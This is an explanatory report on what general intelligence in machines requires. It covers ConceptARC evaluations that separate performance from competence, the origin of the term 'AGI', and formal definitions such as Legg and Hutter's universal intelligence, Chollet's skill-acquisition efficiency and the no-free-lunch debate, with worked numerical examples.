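# Artificial general intelligence without human cognition: what generality requires and what would count as enough

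## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do or learn many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so people writing about AGI tend to use the human mind both as the standard for judging machines and as the model for building them. But a machine might meet the standard without copying the model. Could a machine be generally intelligent, robust and self-directed while working differently from a human mind? What evidence would show that it is general enough for a given purpose, such as serving as a research colleague?

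Two solvers can reach the same correct answer by different rules. In a test called ConceptARC, the solver sees a few demonstrations, each a grid of coloured cells next to the grid it turns into, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared the rules that people and AI models gave along with their answers. In one puzzle, the input is a single line of cells and the answer is one cell. A person and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, both found the correct cell. The person's rule was to select the colour in the middle. The model, which received the colours as numbers, gave the rule of finding the values that occur least often, sorting them in ascending order, and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

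The two rules agree only by coincidence. In a made-up line coded 2, 5, 8, both give 5. The person's rule picks the middle value, and Claude's picks the second smallest of the three equally rare values. If the order changes to 5, 2, 8, the person's rule gives 2, while Claude's still gives 5. The numbers are only labels for colours, so their numerical order should not matter.

Inferring a mind or a mechanism from a model's stated rule requires caution, because the rule may not describe how the model got its answer. Beger and colleagues did find that the output matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. But the rules also vary from run to run. When the team ran each model three times on a sample of puzzles, the rule fell into the same class (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only just over half of the cases. The example therefore illustrates a pattern across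 many answers rather than a fixed habit of Claude's.

### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

Claude is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers usually train these models further to answer questions, reason and use tools. An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Most current agents are language models running in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this loop, because it lets the system try one strategy and change it when the outcome is bad.

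The harness is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code. The difference matters little here, so this report uses "harness" for all of these.

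A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The version of ConceptARC that Beger and colleagues used has 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A benchmark measures a model together with its harness, which includes the tools the model can use. The same model, OpenAI's o3, solved 5.6% of the puzzles when it received them as images and 29.2% when it could also write and run Python code.

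### Five ways of being identical

"Identical to human cognition" can mean at least five things, and arguments about AGI go wrong when the two sides mean different ones.

The least demanding of these is that the machine gives the same outputs as a person. A pocket calculator and a careful bookkeeper agree on every sum, and Claude and the person agree on the puzzle. Such agreement always covers a particular set of tasks, and it can fail on a task outside that set.

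A machine might also have the same profile of strengths and weaknesses, finding hard what people find hard and making the mistakes they make. An average score can hide a large difference here. Given the puzzles as numbers, o3 solved 77% of them, slightly more than the 73% that human participants solved. But the people worked from pictures, and on pictures o3 without tools fell to the 5.6% already mentioned. (Nobody has tested people on the numerical version, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge, so it remains possible that people would stumble there, or take some of the same shortcuts.)

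Another kind of sameness is sameness of procedure, meaning that the inner steps work as the human ones do. The middle-cell puzzle puts this in doubt. Beger's team judged that about 27% of o3's correct answers rested on rules that were wrong or missed the intended concept, against about 7% of people's correct answers. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers could not be classified and the experimenters collected no rules for wrong answers. Still, the wording of the rules also suggests a difference in procedure. People wrote more about objects and shapes, while the models' rules referred more to cells, rows and values. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), a study of how people work through puzzles of this type, concludes that matching human accuracy is not enough to show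 that an AI thinks like a person, and recommends grounding models in human behaviour, including systematic errors.

Whether two procedures are "the same" depends on how finely one describes them. On the middle-cell puzzle, o3 produced the rule "return the middle element", which is the person's rule in other words, so the procedures match at that level. They differ physically, since the person's runs on nerve cells and o3's runs as arithmetic on large tables of numbers. A claim that general intelligence needs human-like processes is therefore incomplete unless the required level of similarity is specified.

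Fourth, the machine might share our kind of physical or living organisation, meaning a brain with a particular layout in a body that has to keep itself alive. A machine's layout may differ a good deal from ours. People who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, so language is a partly separate faculty in humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Scientific American).

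The last kind of sameness is sameness of experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the machine, as there is for a person. This is a question about consciousness, which is separate from the question of intelligence. Knowing how well a system solves unfamiliar problems does not settle whether it feels anything, or vice versa.

These senses are partly related. A machine that copied a living brain cell by cell would presumably share its outputs, weaknesses and procedures, though philosophers would still argue about the machine's experience. A match in output or procedure is much weaker evidence of a match in the other senses. Claude matched the person's output on the puzzle but differed in procedure and physical make-up. o3 matched the person's rule on that puzzle but had a very different profile over the whole set.

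### Robustness and self-direction

Robustness means continuing to perform when the problems, wording or conditions differ from those met before. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 1,600 newly generated puzzles of the ConceptARC type, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids that all follow one rule. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual test grids right on average. When a puzzle counted as solved only if all ten grids were right, even the best model solved fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

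If a model either lacked the rule or had it and always applied it correctly, those two numbers would be nearly equal. If it had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right in about one puzzle in a hundred. The actual result lies between, which suggests that the models often have something close to the rule that works on some grids and fails on others, or that they have the rule and make errors in applying it. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the figures do not describe the strongest systems of 2026.

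Errors in carrying out a rule matter because of a distinction that Beger and colleagues borrow from cognitive science. Performance is what a subject does on a given occasion, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is supposed to reveal. Claude's lucky answer to the middle-cell puzzle is performance without the competence being tested. On puzzles presented as images, o3 showed competence without matching performance. With Python available, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

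Self-direction means choosing steps, sub-goals or goals without a person supplying each one. It comes in degrees, so a claim about it is of little use unless it specifies the degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Such an agent has considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but it may have no freedom to choose the goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often specify the goals. Similarly, a research assistant who plans every analysis for a question somebody else has chosen is self-directed in choosing the analyses but not the question.

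These definitions of robustness and self-direction do not refer to human beings, so they do not settle whether a machine must work as we do to have these properties. Answering that question takes argument and evidence.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races and how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might affect the balance of power between states. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems might be modeled on the brain but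 did not have to be, and they did not have to be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

Gubrud's phrase did not spread. The term that did was coined separately in about 2002, and the people involved give slightly different accounts. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not love but preferred to the alternatives. Somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper to him a few years later. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, credit three of the book's authors, Goertzel, Legg and Voss himself, with coining the term together.

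Goertzel gives two reasons for not keeping "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd and rather insulting label for something like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was very strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" was also appealing because it recalled the *g* factor, the common element that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

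The group wanted to distinguish its aim from "narrow AI", work on one type of problem at a time. Voss and Jovanović explain that when programmers build a system for a single goal, much of the intelligence in the result is the programmers' own, and the system cannot adapt when circumstances or goals change. The group wanted the machine itself to be able to adapt. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, likewise explains the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue and an attempt to return to the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those with serious aims and everyone else. She also points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

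### Generality is not level

Musser treats how many things a system can do and how well it does them as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Years earlier, Goertzel had made much the same distinction between the "generality" of an intelligence and its "degree", and he regarded the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to higher ones.

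Popular usage has since confused generality with level of ability. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now talk about AGI mean a superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. This confusion affects what people conclude from a system's performance. A system that fails at expert work has a limited level of ability, but it may still be general. Beating every expert in one field does not show that a system is general.

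### What is in dispute

Three disagreements remain once the words are straight.

One question is what generality is. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a strong objection to the idea of an intelligence that is good at everything, but a weaker one to the idea that some systems are more general than others. Goertzel holds the second view, and concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. Comparing systems this way requires a criterion. Agüera y Arcas looks at range, and thinks that language models became general once people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher,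 looks at learning, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. A language model can therefore look general by Agüera y Arcas's criterion and still be deficient by Bach's.

People also disagree about whether generality requires human-like processes, including those who introduced the term. Gubrud thought it does not, while Voss and Jovanović think AGI requires human-like cognition, including learning in real time throughout the system's life, forming concepts and monitoring its own reasoning. Each of these requirements could be for an ability that humans have or for the human way of having it. The difference matters because a machine could conceivably learn throughout its life by a method no brain uses. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in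 Nature in February 2026 that many qualities we associate with human cognition are not essential to general intelligence. They warn against anthropocentric bias, the mistake of denying that a system has an ability because it fails, or succeeds, in a way that humans would not.

The remaining dispute is over how much is enough. Chen and his co-authors propose three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance in several domains, and revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans ever make. They judge that leading language models already meet the first two and that AGI does not require the third. Others use different standards, which is partly why the dispute continued after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does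 only what he could do on his own, but faster. That speed is already valuable to someone who wants to get more done in a day, but someone who wants a research colleague may reasonably also expect new ideas and results that hold up on new problems.

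## Definitions of general intelligence that do not mention humans

Several researchers have tried to define general intelligence in terms that apply equally to a person, a crow and a program unlike any that exists today. Such definitions do not specify how a system works, so a machine could satisfy one without thinking as people do. The proposals differ in what they measure, but the same critics object to all of them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that nothing is general, including humans, and that the field should stop aiming for generality.

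### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They drew on about seventy existing definitions, which they published separately as *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Many of these describe something that acts in an environment, pursues goals, and adapts when the goals or the environment change. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

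In the formal version of this definition, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The definition uses rewards because a machine may not understand language. Like a dog, it can be rewarded for doing well even if nobody can explain the task to it in words. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is best. If they are biased, a good learner eventually notices and changes its guess.

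The formula then adds up how well the agent does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, including those that involve chance. No environment in E may pay out more than 1 in total.
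- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent would earn in that environment, averaged over many runs.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it in some fixed programming language. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. An irregular string of the same length almost always has high complexity.
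- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An IQ test marks 10 as correct, and the formula likewise gives higher scores, on average, to agents that expect the simpler pattern.

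The cap on total reward settles how to compare a quick performer with a slow learner. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds the quick performer leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters. When total reward is capped, each environment determines this by how it distributes reward over time, so the definition needs no separate setting for it.

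The resulting ranking of simple agents looks sensible. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the chess computer, also scores very low, because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and mostly repeats those actions, beats Deep Blue. A version that remembers two steps back does better, and one that also plans a step ahead does better still. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know where people would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they think that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

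The formula measures only how well an agent performs, not what happens inside it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine did well across a huge range of environments, they would not care how. They likewise consider understanding relevant only if it changes performance.

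Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence does not require human-like processes. But that follows from how they chose to define it, so it is not evidence about which machines are possible. Someone who thinks only a human-like mind could be general can accept the formula and claim that, in practice, only human-like minds will ever score well on it.

### How the ranking depends on the language

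A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A made-up example with three environments shows how much this can matter. A specialist earns the full reward in environment 1 and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.8 in each of the others.

| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | K (weight) in language A | K (weight) in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
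| Environment 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 (1/4) | 4 (1/16) |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 (1/16) | 2 (1/4) |
| Environment 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 6 (1/64) | 4 (1/16) |
| Specialist's score | | | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Generalist's score | | | 0.1875 | 0.28125 |

In language A the generalist's score is 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.1875, and the specialist scores higher. In language B the generalist scores more than four times as high as the specialist. The ranking changes, even though the agents are the same, because language A has a short description of the one environment that the specialist is good at.

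This effect is limited because a translator program lets one language run programs written in another, so K can't differ between them by more than the translator's length. In the invented case, no K changes by more than 2 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 4, and a lead of more than 16 to 1 would survive the switch. But a translator of only 20 bits allows each weight to change by a factor of about a million.

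Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the language. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, and they say that nobody has found an elegant solution. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions the possible rule of using the universal machine with the fewest internal states. It also notes that AIXI is certain to get the top score only if AIXI and the measure use the same machine. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, says that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. If so, the formula has no content until somebody justifies a language, and people need a reason to share the standard by which that language counts as simple.

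### Turning the definition into a test

K also cannot be computed. Proving that a program is the shortest one for the job requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those never finish running, and no general method can tell which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that this is the halting problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the original as a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to real agents.

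One repair is to replace K with Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore scores 10 + 10 = 20. A tester can find Kt by searching, because the search can abandon any program that has already run too long to beat the best one so far. José Hernández-Orallo used Kt in his C-Test, a set of letter puzzles graded by complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences reach 14. Legg and Hutter called the C-Test the only formal definition they knew of that had produced a usable test, but they objected that the solver only predicts and never acts.

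In Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's "anytime" test, the subject acts, and the examiner can stop at any moment with an estimate that improves the longer the test runs. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) lists the aims of the project built around this idea. The test should suit biological and artificial subjects of any speed and ability, and average results over different kinds of environment. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) adds that the test should converge quickly on the subject's level, and discusses the prospect of putting apes, humans and machines on one scale.

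An anytime test makes the infinite sum manageable by estimating it from a sample. It still needs a computable stand-in for K, such as Kt, which changes what the score means because an environment with a short but very slow program no longer counts as simple. The score also still depends on the choice of language. The test's relevance may be limited too, because most of the weight falls on very short programs. Doing well in thousands of tiny artificial worlds shows that a machine can learn, but it is little evidence of whether the machine could run a laboratory.

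### Why bought skill does not count

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles on which ConceptARC is modelled, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system already has when it starts a task, whether its designers built that in or it came from earlier training. Experience is the practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from anything its priors and practice have prepared it for.

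All this is counted because a developer with enough money can raise a system's score without making it any better at handling something new, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying practice on nearly every case that could come up. Deep Blue is again the obvious example. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Voss and Jovanović make the same criticism of narrow AI.

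Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a new card game, which has a generalisation difficulty of 10 for both. The first system needed 40 units of priors and 60 of experience, and the second needed 5 and 15. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score because it measures only skill. A simplified version of Chollet's formula corrects for priors and experience by dividing the difficulty by their total, which gives 0.1 for the first system and 0.5 for the second.

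If Block's giant table existed, it would score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence but close to zero on Chollet's, because its priors would already contain all the answers. Legg and Hutter's measure takes some account of learning speed, since a slow learner misses out on reward, but it does not lower an agent's score for what the agent knows at the start.

Chollet's measure is attractive for language models because it takes prior knowledge and experience into account, but this is also the main difficulty in applying it. Joscha Bach's complaint about how much language models have to read is about efficiency in Chollet's sense. Calculating that efficiency would require knowing how much of the training data bears on the task, and nobody can say precisely, because the data includes a large part of the internet. The comparison with humans is no easier, because evolution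 supplied priors that nobody has measured. Bennett notes that Chollet's formal definition also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so, like universal intelligence, it depends on the choice of description language and cannot be computed.

Chollet's definition of efficiency does not mention humans, but he recommends measuring progress against human intelligence in particular, which he accepts is general only in a limited sense. The definition refers to "a scope of tasks" without specifying which tasks. Chollet chooses tasks that suit humans, but someone else could choose different ones.

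### Adapting with too little

Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has to act before it has all the facts or has checked every option, and revise later. Wang's program, NARS, works on this assumption. As Bennett describes it, NARS reasons from incomplete and uncertain data and refines what it knows as new information comes in.

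Legg and Hutter reject the clause about resources as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are a fact about the world, the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the extremely capable machines built with it were intelligent. They also say that we do not ordinarily judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

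The rat is a good example against treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to Wang's definition, because his clause describes the conditions under which a system must adapt and does not reward a system for being small. Elsewhere in the same paper, Legg and Hutter themselves say that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since one could simply try a vast number of possible solutions, which is close to Wang's reason for the clause. They differ from Wang in what they limit. Legg and Hutter care about how many rounds of interaction an agent needs, but they let it think for as long as it likes between rounds. AIXI, which can think without limit, therefore scores highest on their measure, whereas on Wang's definition it is not in the situation that calls for intelligence at all.

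All real machines have limits, so the disagreement rarely affects which machine one would prefer, but it does affect how one judges a system that succeeds through enormous computation. Wang considers a solution found by trying everything to be weak evidence of intelligence, however good the solution is.

Bennett starts from Wang's definition and adds an argument about bodies. Hardware (f₂) turns software (f₁) into behaviour, and the environment (f₃) determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Success therefore depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), and changing f₂ or f₃ can make a successful program fail. So Bennett thinks it is pointless to make claims about intelligence based on software alone, and he calls this habit "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The invented case above is a small example of the problem, because the two agents swapped places when only the means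 of describing their environments changed.

His own scale compares whole systems. System A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task that B can, and others besides. This avoids weights, but it will leave most pairs of real systems unranked, because each system can complete some task that the other cannot. For example, if the specialist above can complete only environment 1 and the generalist only environments 2 and 3, the scale does not rank them.

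Bennett also doubts that simplicity is what makes a system general. He argues that a hypothesis generalises well when it constrains behaviour as little as possible while still doing the job, and that short programs generalise only to the extent that they tend to have this property. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least constraining hypothesis improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest one. Binary arithmetic is a very narrow domain, so the same may not hold for systems that deal with language or experiments. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that weighting environments by program length is the only principled option.

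Bennett defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. He says the system needs autonomy and its own motives to do this. The definition mentions a human only to set the level of adaptability required, and the machine need not resemble the scientist in any other way. Of all these proposals, it comes closest to describing a research colleague. It also sets a higher standard than many colleagues meet, since a good laboratory technician may never choose what to investigate.

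### The claim that nothing is general

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv think that all such efforts pursue something that does not exist. They argue that people seem general only because we define generality by what people can do. Evolution shaped us for the skills that survival required, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while for computers chess is easier than walking. They treat Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, as the peak of what human adaptation can achieve in chess, but say he is not good at it by the standard of today's chess programs.

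The chess example confuses generality with level of performance, which Musser and Goertzel distinguish. Carlsen learned a game that evolution did not prepare him for and plays it better than any other human. Programs play it even better, which shows that his performance is limited, but chess is still within his range. To make this an argument about range, Goldfeder and colleagues would have to set a minimum level of performance at which a task counts as within someone's range, and the breadth of human ability would then depend on where they set it.

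Their mathematical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, according to which no single learning or optimising method works best for every problem. For example, a learner might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and have to predict the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, a learner that always predicts that the second digit will repeat is right on four of them, and so is one that always predicts that it will change. Any other rule also gets four, because each pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

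But the result depends on treating all eight strings as equally likely. When the world has some regularity, some learners are better than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each turn up 40% of the time and the other six strings share the remaining 20%. The learner that predicts repetition is then right about 87% of the time, and the one that predicts change about 13%.

Legg and Hutter gave essentially this answer to the same objection in 2007. They are right that the theorem does not apply to their formula, because the theorem assumes that all problems count equally and the formula gives simple problems more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore need another argument for listing universal intelligence as "not feasible".

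One argument against general intelligence is that resources are limited. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but tasks overlap. Someone who has learned to read can use that skill in law, cookery and chemistry without relearning it for each. Also, the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula add up to a finite total, so a finite list of environments accounts for nearly all the weight, and an agent can neglect the rest with little effect on its score.

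The argument about resources is stronger when the tasks conflict. Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer", in which training one model on several conflicting tasks makes it worse at some of them. They also cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that alone. These are good reasons to expect a specialist to beat a generalist of the same size at the specialist's own task, but not to think that a generalist is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues also describe models that send each query to a specialised part of the network. Judged by its behaviour, such a model may have great breadth, and under a definition like Legg and Hutter's it doesn't matter that the breadth comes from a collection of specialists.

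Structure in the environment answers only part of the no-free-lunch objection, because a learner still succeeds only if its assumptions fit its environment. The learner that predicts repetition does well because repetition is common in its world, and it would fail in a world of constant alternation. Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments deserve more weight, where "simple" means having a short description in a chosen language. Science has relied on the same assumption with success, but it is still an assumption. No-free-lunch therefore rules out an intelligence that is good at everything in every possible world, but not one that is good at a very wide range of things in a world as regular as ours.

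### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in December 2025 that he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis thinks the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They disagree, arguing that humans are neither general nor universal. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, real people have finite time, memory and attention, and can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

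This answer rests on a count of the functions that a brain could represent, which can be reconstructed with round numbers. Suppose a rule says yes or no to each setting of a panel of on/off switches. Two switches have four settings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, and writing down an arbitrary rule takes 2ⁿ bits. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it cannot store some rules for just fifty switches, because 2⁵⁰ is a little more than 10¹⁵. The eye sends the brain signals along roughly a million nerve fibres, and the brain can represent only a minuscule fraction of the possible yes-or-no rules on a million inputs.

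The arithmetic is correct, but it counts mostly rules that nobody could want. Nearly all of them are patternless tables that can only be memorised, since learning one case does not help with another. No physical machine could hold them either, so the count does not separate humans from any AI that might be more general. The relevant figure would be the share of rules with a learnable pattern that people can master, which the count does not measure. Echolocation is better evidence because it is structured and useful, and, as Goldfeder and colleagues mention, animals do it well and humans do not.

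Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. With unlimited time and paper, a patient person could beat Carlsen by carrying out every step of a chess program by hand, though the game might take thousands of years. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory. If that makes a system "general", the laptop is general before anyone installs learning software on it. Hassabis speaks of learning, which is more demanding than following instructions, but being equivalent to a Turing machine does not by itself make a system a good learner. The words "given enough" leave out how quickly a system learns and how much data it needs.

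LeCun's side uses "general" for something that no finite system could be, and Hassabis defines it by what a brain could do if it were not finite. Neither usage helps to compare real systems, and their disagreement is no reason to abandon Goertzel's view that some systems are more general than others. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, and whether it is better to build one broad system or many narrow ones.

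### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They do not expect one system to have all these skills, and argue that different systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

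Goldfeder and colleagues ask that any definition describe something achievable, use its terms consistently, and come with a way to measure progress. SAI does well on consistency, since it does not claim to be general, but it is weaker on measurement than it looks. They criticise definitions based on performance for requiring an ever-growing list of benchmarks, and say that a definition based on learning has an obvious measure, speed. But speed has to be measured on particular tasks, so an examiner who wants to know whether a system can adapt to "any task humans can do" must sample from the same endless list. For tasks outside the human range, the definition depends on what counts as useful, which they openly leave undefined.

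Measuring only learning speed also rewards built-in skill, which Chollet wanted to exclude. A system with chess built in will "learn" chess at once. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, and it would be less open to this problem if it kept his correction for priors.

The change of name matters less than it first appears, because many people already use "AGI" to mean a machine that could quickly become better than people at any human task, and at useful tasks beyond those. Goldfeder and colleagues do change what one would test, by moving the emphasis from what a system can do now to how fast it can learn. That is sensible for an AI research colleague, since research keeps producing tasks that nobody had listed.

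### General with respect to which tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove that whether a system is general depends on the tasks one has in mind, as the invented case suggested. He writes AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the way of scoring performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. In Legg and Hutter's formula, μ was a single environment. To qualify, an agent must succeed on most tasks drawn according to μ, learn new ones within the budget, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, and withstand specified disturbances. It must also pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey constraints. None of these conditions mentions a human or a human-like process.

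He concludes that "A is an AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the rest. This is convincing, and it applies to universal intelligence too, where the weights 2^(−K) serve as the task mix and depend on the choice of language. But his proofs establish less than he claims. To show that generality changes with the mix, he compares a mix of one task that the agent does well with a mix of one task that it does badly. It is strange to speak of generality over a single task, and the proof does not show that the verdict would change between two broad, realistic mixes.

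He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make an agent lose its status. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks. His proof shifts some weight onto a task that the agent fails, but it has to shift more than 5%. An agent that succeeds on everything in the original mix would survive a shift of 1%, because it would then fail on only 1% of tasks. An agent already failing on 4.9% could lose its status after a shift of just over 0.1%, but any standard with a cut-off treats borderline cases that way. A similar proof about robustness works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

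Majumdar's last main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. He derives this from Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide every case of any non-trivial question about what programs do. He infers that an AI could not reliably certify its own generality or that of an improved successor. But the theorem rules out only a method that is correct for every agent. An examiner can still draw a few hundred tasks from a stated mix, run one agent on them, and estimate how often it succeeds. The budget in Majumdar's definition makes this easier because it guarantees that each trial ends.

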